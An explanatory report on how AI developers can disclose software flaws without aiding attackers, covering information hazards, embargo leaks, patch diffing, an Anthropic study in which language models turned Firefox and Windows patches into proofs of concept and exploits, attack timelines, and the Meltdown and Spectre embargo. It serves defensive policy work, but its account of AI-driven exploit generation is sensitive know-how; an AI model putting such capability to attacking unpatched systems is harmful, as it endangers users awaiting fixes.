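# How AI developers can warn defenders about software flaws without tipping off attackers

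## How a warning about a flaw can help an attacker

A vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake in software or hardware that lets someone do what the design forbids, such as reading another person's files or taking over a machine. People have long found flaws by reading code and by feeding programs input that their designers did not expect. AI models can now do much of this work, and the companies that develop them, including Anthropic and OpenAI, use them to find dangerous flaws in software that other people write, ship and run. The company that finds a flaw usually cannot fix it, so someone else has to write the fix and many more people have to install it. None of them can start until someone tells them about the flaw, but information that helps a defender find it will often help an attacker find it too.

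Finders have dealt with this in several ways. *Vulnerability Coordination Under the Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) describes two older practices. In direct disclosure, the finder and the vendor settle the matter privately and may never tell anyone else. In full disclosure, the finder publishes at once, possibly without warning the vendor. The usual practice today is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder first privately tells those who can fix the flaw, and the public hears later, on an agreed schedule. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a Carnegie Mellon University group that has coordinated disclosures since 1988, reduces the process in *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017) to repeatedly asking "who else should I tell?" until the answer is no one.

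### One flaw, from finder to user

In this invented example, an AI lab's model reads the source code of a free library that decodes image files. Thousands of programs use the library so their developers don't have to write their own decoders. The model finds a flaw and produces a proof of concept, which is code or data that shows a flaw is real without being a complete attack. Here it is a damaged image that makes the library crash. To break in, an attacker would still need to build an exploit, which is working code that uses the flaw to gain access or control. At this point the flaw is a zero-day, meaning the library's maintainers have had no time to prepare a fix.

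The lab writes to the maintainer, a volunteer. The maintainer, who writes the shared code, is "upstream", and everyone who builds that code into products or runs it is "downstream". For this library, that includes the Linux distributions that package it, a phone maker, a printer maker and a bank whose website accepts photographs of checks. They are downstream defenders, who must act on the finding although they did not write the flawed code. The lab and the maintainer agree on an embargo, which means everyone they tell will keep the flaw secret until a set date, 60 days away. According to CERT/CC's *Embargo Principles*, the purpose is to hold back publication while vendors prepare their defenses.

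A week later the maintainer has a patch, a small change to the code that removes the mistake. The project is public, so anyone can read the patch in its repository. The maintainer makes it a silent fix by giving it a dull title and not mentioning security. Readers can still compare the code before and after the change to learn what it repaired, a routine skill called patch diffing. The time between a fix becoming visible and its installation on users' systems is called the patch gap. During that gap the flaw is an N-day, meaning that it is known or patched but still present on every system that has not been updated.

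How long the gap lasts depends on who is downstream. The distributions may rebuild their packages within days, but the phone maker has to test the new library on every model it supports. The printer may need new firmware, and CERT/CC's guide warns that some embedded devices have to be physically replaced. Even when an update is ready, users who have never heard of the library may postpone installing it.

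*A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (Hasan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) covers 832 flaws in shared libraries from Maven, which many Java programmers use to fetch other people's code. Among the 593 flaws with complete dates, about 82% had a repaired release before they appeared in the National Vulnerability Database, the US government's public list. For the rest, projects that used the libraries waited between a few days and more than four months for a repaired release. Even when a repaired release existed, projects were often slow to install it. Of the 1,677 project updates that the researchers could date, 85.3% came after the public listing, and half of those came more than 88 days after it. The overall picture is probably worse, since the sample includes only projects that eventually updated, about 4% of the exposed cases.

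Few of those projects seem to have been reacting to a warning. Hasan and colleagues read a sample of 171 update records and found that only 7% mentioned the vulnerability, while the rest looked like routine maintenance. The median delay after a release was 10.4 days for projects that had set up a tool for automatic version updates, compared with 110.6 days for projects with no sign of that tool.

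### What a report, a hint and an announcement give away

In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) named the problem the lab faces. An information hazard is a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm." Three of the many kinds of information hazard he identified apply to the messages a lab might send.

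A full report is what Bostrom calls a data hazard, meaning specific data that someone could use to cause harm almost as is. His examples are the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen and the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. The lab's report gives the file and line of the flaw and includes the image that triggers the crash. The maintainer needs all of that, but an attacker who obtained it would have most of the work already done.

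A hint is an idea hazard. Suppose the lab tells a conference audience that image decoders tend to mishandle one kind of damaged file, without giving a file name or an image that causes a crash. Bostrom points out that a suitably prepared person may need only the general idea, because they can work out the details.

A lab might announce only that it has found a serious flaw in a particular library and will publish in 60 days. This is mainly an attention hazard, the risk created by directing people to potent information even when it is already "known." The category fits open-source software very well. The library's code, including the flaw, has been public for years, and users were protected because attackers had so many other places to look. Bostrom describes an adversary who must search through countless possible avenues and benefits from any pointer to the promising ones.

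Security practitioners reached the same view from experience. CERT/CC's *Disclosure Timing* advises "Don't tease," on the ground that knowing a flaw exists in some feature of a product is enough for a skilled person to find it. This is a practitioner's judgment, not a measurement. *Vulnerability Embargos Are Dead* (2026), from the blog Rants of a deranged squirrel, quotes a test that gives a rough sense of how much a pointer helps. The security company Aisle took flaws that Anthropic had publicized, extracted the relevant code and showed it to small, cheap AI models. All eight models found the best-known flaw, which was in the FreeBSD operating system. The blog acknowledges that Aisle already knew where to look. An announcement that names the affected library also narrows the search, but much less, because a library is much larger than an excerpt.

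Saying nothing about a flaw also carries risks. Bostrom notes that clumsy concealment often backfires because an adversary who notices it infers that the secret is valuable. A hurried, unexplained change to a rarely updated library can look like such concealment. Installing patches also takes effort, and CERT/CC observes that knowing about a vulnerability often motivates people to do it, so silent fixes reach far fewer systems.

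A lab that wants to prove what it knew, and when, without releasing its report can publish a hash commitment. This is a digital fingerprint that anyone can check the report against once it is released. A well-made fingerprint reveals nothing of the report's text, but if the lab names the affected software library alongside it, that may help attackers find the flaw.

### Which order of events is good for defenders

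Whether a warning does harm depends heavily on what has happened before it goes out. Allen Householder and Jonathan Spring, of Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, built a model of this in 2021 and developed it in *Are We Skillful or Just Lucky?* (2022). Their model reduces a disclosure to six events, which CERT/CC's *Events in a Vulnerability Lifecycle* defines.

| Letter | Event | In the invented case |
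|---|---|---|
| V | Vendor aware | The maintainer reads the lab's report |
| F | Fix ready | The maintainer has a patch that works |
| D | Fix deployed | Phones, printers and the bank's servers run the repaired version |
| P | Public aware | Outsiders learn of the flaw, from an announcement or by comparing versions |
| X | Exploit public | Someone publishes enough detail for others to reproduce the attack |
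| A | Attacks observed | Someone finds evidence that attackers have used the flaw |

CERT/CC's *Sequences of Events and Possible Histories in CVD* counts 70 possible orders for six events, out of 720 arrangements. A vendor must know about a flaw (V) before it can have a fix ready (F), and the fix must be ready before anyone can install it (D). The model also assumes that vendors immediately learn whatever the public learns, and that a public exploit makes the public aware of the flaw.

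CERT/CC's *On the Desirability of Possible Histories* ranks them using twelve preferences. Nine put each of the defenders' three steps (V, F and D) before each of the three events that help or reveal attackers (P, X and A). If the public learns of a flaw first, attackers learn of it too while the vendor has nothing to offer, and if attacks come first, attackers are already far ahead. Two more put public awareness before a public exploit and before attacks, because many owners won't act until they hear of a flaw. The twelfth puts a public exploit before attacks, because CERT/CC judges that attackers have a bigger advantage when the attacks come first. CERT/CC adds that it is not taking a position on whether anyone should publish exploits.

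The best order is therefore V, F, D, P, X, A, which satisfies all twelve preferences, and the worst is A, X, P, V, F, D, which satisfies none. The best order requires everyone to install the fix before the public hears of the flaw. A company that runs its own web service can do that because it both writes the fix and deploys it. The maintainer of the image library can't, because the printer's owner has to know there is something to install. For shared software, the realistic target is V, F, P, D, X, A, which satisfies eleven of the twelve. The only preference it misses is deployment before publicity, and the delay between the two is the patch gap.

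Some of these orderings are easier to achieve than others. CERT/CC calculates that if every event still possible at each step were equally likely to come next, the vendor would learn of a flaw before attacks three times in four, but the fix would be deployed before the public knew of the flaw less than one time in 25. Good coordination can improve on these odds. CERT/CC's *Observing CVD in the Wild* applied the model to 2,694 flaws that Microsoft patched between March 2017 and May 2020, and found that a fix was ready before the public knew of the flaw in 97% of cases and before observed attacks in 99%. These figures cover one large company fixing its own products, count only the attacks that somebody noticed, and don't show when customers installed the fixes.

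The model has two limits that matter for the cases in this report. First, it scores the order of events but not the time between them, as its developers acknowledge, so a year between publication and the first attack scores the same as an afternoon. Second, a flaw in a shared component needs fixes from the component's maintainer and from the vendors that build it in, and CERT/CC notes that each of these needs separate tracking. The maintainer's announcement may be well timed for the distributions, where F is long past, but far too early for the printer maker, where F is still months away.

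### Four ways a secret gets out

An embargo is meant to keep a flaw secret until defenders are ready. It fails if a recipient leaks the flaw, the fix reveals it, an announcement hints at it, or someone else finds it independently.

Most leaks by recipients have ordinary causes. CERT/CC's *Intentional or Accidental Leaks* mentions an email copied to someone who shouldn't have received it and a conference guest who says too much, as well as deliberate disclosure. Warning even one company can put the information in front of many people. *Rants of a deranged squirrel* counts at least a couple of dozen, including developers, a security team, two sets of managers and perhaps lawyers and executives, plus anyone who has broken into their mailboxes. In 2023 the firmware company Phoenix Technologies, apparently by mistake, published its advisory on the LogoFAIL flaws eight days before the agreed date.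 It later took the advisory down.

A fix can reveal a flaw even if everyone who was warned about it keeps quiet. Many researchers and attackers routinely read new patches to find the ones that repair something dangerous. They can read the changes directly in open-source software, and for closed products they compare the old and new programs using tools that get better every year. A vendor that patches early therefore exposes all the others that share the flaw.

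An announcement can do damage even if it contains no technical details. CERT/CC counts a post that says only that a product has a new flaw as a leak. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which hosts open-source projects, has a template *Embargo Policy* that forbids recipients of embargoed information even to hint at what they know.

No policy can prevent rediscovery, in which someone else independently finds the same flaw, because an embargo binds only those who agreed to it. Rants of a deranged squirrel describes a Windows flaw from 2009 that at least six finders reported separately, and others may have found it without reporting it. The blog predicts more rediscoveries as people use similar AI tools on the same code. It presents this as an educated guess, and the reasoning is sound, because the more of the searching a tool does, the less the results depend on who uses it.

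Once an embargoed flaw becomes known, however that happens, CERT/CC advises ending the embargo immediately and publishing whatever guidance exists. Red Hat, a large Linux distributor, also goes straight to public disclosure after a leak.

### How many people to tell

Of the four failures, leaks by recipients are the one that the length of the list directly affects, and simple arithmetic shows how. As an illustration only, suppose each recipient leaks with probability 1%, independently of the others. The chance that one recipient keeps quiet is 0.99, the chance that all *n* do is 0.99 multiplied by itself *n* times, and so

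chance of at least one leak = 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

That comes to about 10% for 10 recipients, 39% for 50 and 87% for 200. The partner group in Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) grew from roughly 50 members to roughly 200 in June.

Nobody knows the true leak rate per recipient, and the overall risk depends heavily on it. At 0.1% per recipient, a warning sent to 200 recipients has only an 18% chance of leaking. The rate also varies between recipients. CERT/CC's *Adding Participants to an Embargoed Case* warns of companies whose weak security regularly lets adversaries learn of flaws early, and of companies that must by law pass what they know to a government agency that never agreed to the embargo. The choice of recipients can therefore matter more than their number. If 49 recipients each have a 0.1% chance of leaking and one has a 30% chance, the overall chance of a leak is about 33%.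 Without that one recipient, it is about 5%.

The formula's assumption that recipients leak independently is also wrong. Recipients may share a mailing list or a reporting platform, where one intrusion exposes the secret for all of them. For a given individual leak rate, these linked risks make the formula overestimate the chance of a leak, because the failures bunch together. Onward sharing makes it underestimate that chance, because each recipient may quietly tell others. The formula also ignores how long the secret must be kept. CERT/CC's *Maintaining Pre-Disclosure Secrecy* holds that shortening an embargo is a more reliable protection than trimming the list, and it recommends telling those who must write the patch early and those who only pass it on or install it later.

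Warning only a few parties can also leave defenders exposed. Some organizations tell only the vendors of affected products. CERT/CC considers this adequate for simple cases, but not when a flaw affects many industries, when hospitals or power grids run the software, or when the person who best understands the problem works elsewhere. A short list can be unfair too, since a service provider that hears early can protect its customers while its competitor cannot. A vendor left off the list learns of the flaw when attackers do, on publication, and only then starts work on a fix. When a severe flaw emerged in Log4j, a logging component used in a huge range of products, CERT/CC notified 1,643 vendors and was fairly sure it had still missed more than a few. But even if each of those vendors had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking the secret, the chance of a leak would be about four in five.

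## What a published patch tells an attacker: studies from 2008 to 2026

Even if everyone who gets an early warning keeps it secret, the patch eventually reaches everyone who uses the software, including attackers. Once the embargo ends, defenders' remaining protection depends on how much attackers can learn from the patch and how fast.

### Exploits made from patches in 2008

Security specialists were already doing patch diffing by hand in 2008, when *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible*, by Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues, tested whether software could turn a patch into an exploit. Their system received only the two versions of a program, without source code, and searched for an input that attacks the old version but not the new one. It succeeded on all five Microsoft programs they tried, each of which had been patched for a serious flaw. It usually took a few minutes,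 and once took under 30 seconds. For three of the flaws, the researchers knew of no public exploit.

The approach works on a common kind of mistake, in which a program accepts an input it should have refused. The patch adds the missing check, which shows where the mistake was and which inputs the program now refuses. The researchers studied only patches of this kind, leaving out, for example, those that make room for an oversized input instead of refusing it. They needed several variants of their method because no single variant worked on all five programs.

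Within weeks, Errata Security's *Automatic patch-based exploit generation* (2008) objected to the word "exploit" in the title of Brumley and colleagues' paper. It called the paper overstated because a working attack takes many steps and the researchers had automated only one of them, in certain cases. The objection is partly right. Brumley and colleagues counted any input that breaks a safety rule as an exploit, even if it only caused a crash, so some of their results were closer to what this report calls proofs of concept. One input did read files that should have been private, and another froze the whole machine. The other three at first only crashed the program, and the researchers needed repeated attempts to take control of it. But an attacker who can use a patch to produce a reliable crash within minutes already knows where the flaw is and what triggers it.

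Brumley and colleagues worried mainly about how vendors deliver patches. Windows Update staggered its deliveries to avoid overloading its servers, and an earlier study had found that it took about 24 hours for 80% of computers to check for a new patch. Someone who received the patch early could therefore attack computers whose owners had not yet had a chance to download it. The researchers concluded that defenders should treat anyone who has a patch as "armed with an exploit."

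The researchers discussed three remedies. A vendor could hide the real change among many meaningless ones, but a better comparison tool might still find it, and the extra changes could slow the program down. The vendor could instead send the patch out encrypted and, once most computers had it, broadcast a short key that unlocks it everywhere at once. Computers that were offline would miss the key, though, and everyone else would have to wait for a repair already on their machines, which is hard to defend if some attackers are already using the flaw. The vendor could also let computers pass the patch to each other to deliver it faster, but the researchers weren't sure this would be fast enough. All three remedies concern delivery, so they don't help when owners have the update but don't install it.

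### Picking out Firefox's fixes before their release

With a closed product such as Windows, an attacker has to wait for the patch to ship. Many open-source projects put a fix in their public repository first and ship it days or weeks later. They have relied on the volume of other changes to hide the fix. The main repository of the Firefox browser received an average of 38.6 changes a day, including only 0.34 security fixes.

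Barth, Li and colleagues (2011), in *How Open Should Open Source Be?*, measured how well security fixes are hidden among other changes. They replayed the development of Firefox 3, with its 125 security fixes and 14,416 other changes, to see what an attacker could have known each day. At first, security fixes were very easy to identify. The description of a change usually gave a bug report number, and Mozilla, which develops Firefox, kept reports of security flaws closed to the public, so a closed report marked the change as a security fix. On 260 of 300 days, an attacker could have identified at least one security fix that users did not yet have.

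Attackers had already noticed this, and Mozilla had begun to disguise the descriptions. So the researchers assumed the descriptions revealed nothing and gave a standard statistical program only what remained visible, such as who made a change, its size, the part of the browser it touched and the time of day. By combining these individually weak clues, the program ranked a real security fix first for 34% of an eight-month period. An attacker who read the top two changes every day would have added 148 days of exposure over the 229 days studied, raising users' total exposure to 6.4 times what slow installation alone would have caused.

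An attacker who had no clues and read two random changes a day would still have added 82 days. On the next version, Firefox 3.5, an attacker with the program's help would have done about as well, adding 113 days over about five and a half months, but random reading would have added only 44 days.

These figures count days on which an attacker could have known about an undisclosed flaw, not attacks. Barth and colleagues also assumed that the attacker recognizes a security fix on reading it. When they instead let the attacker overlook one fix every day, the attacker had to read twelve changes a day rather than two to get about the same result. In 2011 that was a real burden, because each reading took an expert's time. They did not test how hard it is to turn a fix into an exploit.

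### Anthropic's N-day study

In June 2026, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues took up that question in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, using Anthropic's own large language models (LLMs). They note that defenders used to have weeks to install a patch before attackers exploited the flaw. The WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft's patch, and of 25 flaws that the security company Mandiant analyzed in 2020, 16 took a month or more to exploit. The study centers on Claude Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's most capable model, which was not public. The researchers also tested public models with their safeguards turned off, so those results show what the models can do, not what an ordinary customer would get from them.

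The first test used 18 security patches for Firefox's JavaScript engine, the component that runs programs inside web pages. The researchers chose Firefox partly because it is close to the best case for defenders. It downloads updates automatically, and for these patches the median time between the fix becoming public and the release was 19 days, which is fast for the industry. Each model received the source code change, the component's name, Mozilla's severity rating, and copies of the engine from before and after the fix, but had no internet access. The researchers also withheld Mozilla's advisory, the closed bug report, and the maintainer's test for the fix.

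A proof of concept counted only if it crashed the old engine but not the repaired one. With three attempts per patch, Mythos Preview succeeded on 14 of the 18 patches. It produced its first proof of concept in about 12 minutes and had 13 within 40 minutes. Opus 4.8, the best of the public models, succeeded on 11 patches, and the older Opus 4.5 on 2. The researchers then gave three models 50 attempts at each patch to see how reliable they were. Mythos Preview succeeded every time on seven patches, while Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 each succeeded every time on one.

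An exploit also had to read a secret from a file that the engine is supposed to block access to. Mythos Preview wrote eight exploits, the first in just under an hour and all eight in roughly 12 hours. Opus 4.8 wrote two, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 wrote one each, and the other models wrote none.

Mozilla published the fix used to build that first exploit about 18 days before it shipped Firefox 148, which included the fix. Someone running Mythos Preview on the day the fix was published could therefore have had a working exploit more than two weeks before users could install the update. This lead is hypothetical because the researchers used only fixes that had been public for at least 90 days, so nobody had these exploits while Firefox users were waiting.

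The second test gave the models no source code. It covered 21 flaws in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, from January and February 2026, after the models' training data ended. Each model got the old and new compiled programs, other public technical files and Microsoft's short advisory, roughly what an attacker would have on the day of release. Mythos Preview crashed the unpatched system with 18 of the 21 flaws. The first crash took 31 minutes, and all 18 took less than six hours and cost about $2,200 in usage fees. The public models were not far behind at this stage, with 15 for Opus 4.8 and 13 each for Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6.

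Public models fell behind Mythos Preview at the next stage, which was to produce full exploits that give a user with few rights complete control of the machine. Mythos Preview produced eight at a total cost of $15,700, or about $2,000 each. No public model finished one, although Opus 4.8 came close several times.

Microsoft rates how likely attackers are to exploit each flaw, and had rated 14 of these 21 as "less likely" or "unlikely." Mythos Preview produced proofs of concept for 13 of the 14 and a full exploit for one that Microsoft had called unlikely. Xiao and colleagues explain that Microsoft calibrates its ratings to human researchers. An organization that uses the ratings to decide which patches can wait may therefore be delaying fixes for flaws that an AI model can already exploit.

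Several features of the study limit what it shows about real attacks. The Firefox test ran on the engine alone, and the full browser has more barriers for an attacker to cross. The Windows flaws are useful only to someone who already has an account on the machine. An attacker with a working exploit also still has to find vulnerable targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection, which the researchers acknowledge takes time and resources. They argue that automating exploit writing matters more than automating an average step of an attack, because exploit writing used to depend most on scarce experts.

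Anthropic also tested its own models, and it has a commercial interest in showing that they are capable. The scoring makes exaggerated counts unlikely, because graders ran each Firefox submission on both versions of the engine and each Windows submission on a fresh machine. But Anthropic chose the patches, and its specialists built the environment in which the models worked. Anthropic did not test its claim that a lone operator could do the same "with no specialized expertise." In other ways, the task may have been harder than a real attack, because an attacker could make more than three attempts and could use the maintainer's test whenever the project publishes it with the fix.

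The 2008 system handled one type of repair and often stopped at a crash. The models worked on a wider range of flaws and reached full control on some of them, eight of 18 in one case and eight of 21 in the other.

### How soon real attacks follow

Bilge and Dumitras (2012), in *Before We Knew It*, studied real attacks using records from 11 million computers running Symantec's security products. They found 18 flaws that attackers had used before public disclosure, for an average of 312 days. For 15 of the 18 flaws, these early attacks reached fewer than 1,000 of the computers. After disclosure, the number of attacks grew by a factor of 2 to 100,000.

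That range, often the first number people cite against publishing, covers only flaws for which attackers already had a working exploit before disclosure. Much of the growth probably came from other criminals copying those exploits, as Bilge and Dumitraş suggest, and not from anyone studying the patch. The researchers also changed their measure at disclosure, from downloads of malicious files to detections by antivirus software, which had by then been updated to recognize the attacks. Their more useful result here is that, among flaws that attackers began to exploit only after disclosure, 42% were exploited within 30 days.

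The newest figures come from security companies, which start timing at different events and count different flaws. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) presents findings from Mandiant, now part of Google. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) analyzes the company VulnCheck's catalog of exploited flaws. *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers figures from Rapid7, and *Hackers Exploit Flaws Within 35 Minutes, CrowdStrike Finds* (Cerrudo, 2026) covers figures from CrowdStrike. *What 500,000 servers saw* (CrowdSec, 2026) uses attack reports from CrowdSec's own network of servers.

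| Data | Clock starts at | Exploited flaws counted | Time until attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google (Kutscher) | Release of the patch | 2025 | Average of −7 days (estimate) |
| VulnCheck (Garrity) | Entry in the public list of flaws | 495, first half of 2026 | Median of 80 days; 23% on or before the day of entry |
| Rapid7 (Pogorelec) | Public disclosure | 43 severe flaws, third quarter of 2026 | Average of 3 days; 71% within a week |
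| CrowdSec | Publication of the flaw | 332, late 2024 to mid-2026 | 36% within a day |
| CrowdStrike (Cerrudo) | Publication of a proof of concept | Those with a public proof of concept | 91% within 48 hours; fastest in 35 minutes |

Google's average time from patch to exploitation was 63 days in 2018 and −1 day in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. An average below zero means that attackers exploited many of the flaws before a patch existed. It shows that zero-day attacks matter a great deal, but it is almost no evidence of how fast attackers learn from patches. VulnCheck's median is much longer because its catalog includes flaws that attackers began exploiting months or years after publication.

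Every row also leaves out flaws that nobody is known to have exploited, which are the great majority. VulnCheck added 1.4 exploited flaws to its catalog for every 100 new flaws published in the first half of 2026. CrowdStrike's 91% therefore means that when attackers use a flaw with a public proof of concept, they usually start within two days, not that they exploit nine out of ten new flaws.

Attackers can exploit the flaws they want most within a day of a patch's release. React2Shell, a flaw in widely used software for building websites, became public together with its patches on December 3, 2025. SiliconANGLE, citing CrowdStrike's research, reports that working exploit code appeared the next day and that two groups linked to China were attacking within 24 hours. Infosecurity Magazine's *China-Linked Threat Actors Weaponize New Vulnerabilities in Under a Day* (2026) reports that, according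 to CrowdStrike's researchers, attackers were already this fast before the most advanced AI was used in vulnerability research. The researchers expect the delay to shrink further.

Whether AI has already sped up attacks in general is less clear. VulnCheck's median fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. But attackers exploited about 200 flaws within a month of publication, roughly the same number as in the two previous years, even though the number of published flaws rose sharply. Garrity also traced 1,061 flaws found with AI and could confirm attacks on 14 of them, about the same share as for flaws in general. Rapid7 found that AI played an operational part in only 8% of the threat reports it tracked in the third quarter. Either attackers have not yet made broad use of the ability that Anthropic measured, or nobody has caught them doing it. Attacks often come to light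 long after a flaw is published, so the 2026 counts will grow.

Defenders are much slower than any of these attackers. The credit-rating company Moody's found that they take a median of 87 days to patch even flaws already known to be under attack (Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*).

### An embargo that ends when the patch ships

Many embargoes end on the day the patch ships. That made sense when attackers needed weeks to turn a patch into an exploit, because diligent owners could install the update in that time. For the eight Firefox flaws that Mythos Preview exploited, the work took at most about 12 hours, while a typical fix in the study was public for 19 days before its release. Windows machines managed through Microsoft's Autopatch service get updates sooner than most, but Autopatch typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90%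 of them and forces a restart only on day 11.

An embargo therefore protects users only until the fix becomes public, even if the parties agreed on a later date. In open-source projects, the fix may be public well before the announcement, as happened in 2026 when a public fix exposed the Linux flaw Dirty Frag. To keep a flaw secret until a certain day, the parties have to keep both the patch and the report private until then.

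When several vendors share a flaw, the first patch can reveal it to attackers and put the other vendors' customers at risk. The vendors could agree to release their patches on the same day, but then everyone has to wait for the slowest vendor and keep the flaw secret for longer. The faster attackers can learn to exploit a flaw from its patch, the greater the risk to a slow vendor's customers if the others release first, and the harder it is to decide whether to wait.

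Some finders hold back the technical details for a while after the patch is out. This still delays attackers who can't make their own proof of concept and have to wait for someone to publish one. CrowdStrike's figures suggest that many attackers move as soon as that happens. But holding back the details does not stop an attacker who can work out the flaw from the patch, and the Anthropic study suggests that access to a strong model could let many more people do that.

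### Can a vendor hide the fix?

One reply is that vendors should make fixes harder to notice by releasing them silently or disguising them as routine changes. The Firefox data give this idea some support. A perfect disguise would have reduced the attacker who read two changes a day to random guessing, cutting the added exposure from 148 days to 82. An attacker who isn't watching the project closely might miss the fix entirely.

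But 82 days is still a long time, and no disguise is perfect. The most useful single clue in Firefox was the author's name, because a small group of security specialists wrote many of the fixes. Hiding it would have saved only about eight days on average and would have broken Mozilla's agreement with its contributors. Barth and colleagues concluded that disguising fixes is an ongoing contest that favors the attacker, because the project would have to hide every one of the many weak clues an attacker can combine.

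Keeping source code closed clearly did little to protect Windows in either study, even though it leaves outsiders with only compiled programs to examine. The 2008 system worked without source code, and Mythos Preview produced proofs of concept for 86% of the Windows patches, compared with 78% of the patches for Firefox, which is open source. The flaws were different, so we can't conclude from these rates that closed code is easier to attack.

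AI models may also make silent fixes less effective by making it easy to read every change. The evidence for this is still thin. In Anthropic's tests, the researchers told the models which changes to examine, so the results don't show how well a model would pick a silent fix out of thousands of ordinary changes. The most relevant report is an anecdote in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, by the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026). It quotes an open-source developer whose AI agents found a flaw "just by knowing roughly what it was about," before the public patch was available. It also quotes the programmer Simon Willison, who says this speed seems incompatible with how open-source projects now run embargoes. One developer's experience with one flaw doesn't establish how often this would work. If it is at all typical, though, a silent fix fails once anyone reveals which part of the software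 it concerns.

How much a silent fix harms defenders depends on how they update. Firefox users lose little, since the browser downloads the fix whether or not they know why. But a bank that must schedule downtime for each update, or a device maker that copies selected changes into its own version, relies partly on the maintainer's description when deciding whether to apply a change. They may wait if the title is bland, even though an attacker who reads the code can still recognize the security fix. Microsoft unintentionally created a similar problem by giving low ratings to flaws that Mythos Preview could trigger.

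To avoid some of this, Barth and colleagues proposed that Firefox's developers put security fixes in a private copy of the code and merge them into the public one on the day users receive the update. The fixes would get less testing, because the many volunteers who run Firefox's daily test versions and report crashes wouldn't receive them before release. If more updates cause problems, users have a reason to delay the next one. The researchers suggested having a group of trusted testers do this work instead, possibly under a confidentiality agreement. A larger group catches more mistakes but is easier for an attacker to join. Someone who finds a flaw faces the same trade-off when deciding how many people to warn.

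Developing a patch privately prevents exposure only until release. On release day attackers can start comparing versions, and many open-source licenses require the project to publish the source code anyway. After that, protecting users depends on speed. Mozilla has moved Firefox's small updates from a monthly to a roughly weekly schedule, and Xiao and colleagues recommend that other vendors and their customers also install patches faster. In the longer run they would prefer to reduce the number of flaws, for example by rewriting critical components in programming languages that rule out common memory mistakes. Medical devices and industrial control systems will benefit least from faster releases, because their owners may have to wait for a fixed maintenance window or the manufacturer's firmware to install a patch.

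## Meltdown and Spectre: a seven-month embargo that ended six days early

In 2017 several of the largest technology companies had to fix flaws in most modern processors without letting anyone else find out about them. Part of the fix had to go into Linux, an open-source operating system that runs much of the cloud, and its developers did that work in public.

Meltdown and Spectre are the names of three related flaws in speculative execution, a technique in which a processor saves time by guessing which instructions a program will need next and running them early. The processor throws away the results of wrong guesses, but according to Communications of the ACM, those guesses leave traces in the chip that a malicious program can detect by timing how quickly the chip fetches data. The program could use these traces to work out what other programs or the operating system had in memory, including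 passwords and encryption keys. Meltdown affected most Intel processors and some Arm designs. Spectre affected AMD processors as well and was harder to exploit but also harder to repair.

No company could fix Meltdown and Spectre alone. In his Senate testimony, *Complex Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities*, CERT/CC manager Art Manion (2018) explained that only redesigned chips would fully remove most of the flaws. Until then, protection generally required both new microcode (the low-level instructions inside a processor), which chip makers write, and changes to operating systems, which other companies write. Because Intel sells parts rather than finished computers, it also depended on computer makers and cloud companies to get updates to users. Manion called disclosure between one finder and one vendor "largely a solved problem" but said disclosure among many vendors was still unsolved.

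### Who knew, and when

Jann Horn worked at Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in other companies' products as well as Google's. On June 1, 2017, he reported the flaws to Intel, AMD and Arm. Project Zero normally publishes after 90 days, which would have been the end of August. Intel (2018) wrote in a letter to a House committee that Google extended the deadline to January 9, 2018, after consulting the companies that were developing fixes. SearchSecurity's *Intel Spectre vulnerability memo raises questions of OEM disclosures* gives several more dates from a confidential Intel memo.

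| Date | Days since the report | Event |
|---|---|---|
| June 1, 2017 | 0 | Project Zero reports the flaws to Intel, AMD and Arm |
| Mid-July | About 45 | Google's own incident response team hears of them |
| August 7 | 67 | Project Zero agrees to extend its deadline |
| October 25 | 146 | Rumors reach some Linux kernel developers |
| November 29 | 181 | Intel tells computer makers about one of the Spectre flaws |
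| December 3 | 185 | Researchers in Graz, Austria, finish their own attack |
| December 24 | 206 | Intel gives other companies its first microcode updates for Spectre |
| January 2, 2018 | 215 | The Register publishes an article explaining much of Meltdown |
| January 3 | 216 | Google and Intel go public |
| January 9 | 222 | Planned publication |

Google's late start was an accident. At a conference panel covered in SearchSecurity's *Meltdown and Spectre disclosure suffered "extraordinary miscommunication"* (2018), Matt Linton of Google's incident response team said that Project Zero deliberately gives Google no early notice of flaws. Its email to the chip makers mentioned that it had told nobody else, including Google, and that telling others was now their job. They missed that line and assumed Google already knew. As a result, Google, one of the world's largest cloud companies, was missing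 from the chip makers' list of recipients for six weeks, even though it controlled the disclosure date.

Linux developers waited much longer. Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the kernel's senior maintainers, told a conference that some of them first heard rumors on October 25. According to eWeek, he said they heard those only because another very large operating system vendor had pressed Intel to tell them.

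The researchers at Graz University of Technology found Meltdown independently and emailed Intel on the day they had a working attack. The Verge's *Keeping Spectre Secret* (2018) reports that they waited nine days to talk to Intel, then learned that the company already knew. Neither Google nor Intel could have ruled out that an attacker had made the same discovery.

### How outsiders worked out the secret

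The Graz team had already unintentionally supplied much of the public evidence. By mid-2017 it had written a Linux patch called KAISER to stop a less serious attack that revealed where the kernel keeps things in memory. KAISER removes almost all of the kernel's memory from the part that ordinary programs can address. The Taipei Times (2018) reports that the team did not yet know this would also help prevent Meltdown. Developers could therefore work on the patch openly and give its original purpose as the reason.

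That reason did not explain the hurry. On December 20, Corbet (2017) reported in *The current state of kernel page-table isolation*, on the Linux news site LWN, that patches made public only at the end of October were approaching their final form. Changes this deep in the kernel usually go through many rounds of argument first. One observer thought the work looked like "a security patch being readied under pressure from a deadline" (The Verge, quoted in Willison, 2018, *How the industry-breaking Spectre bug stayed secret for seven months*).

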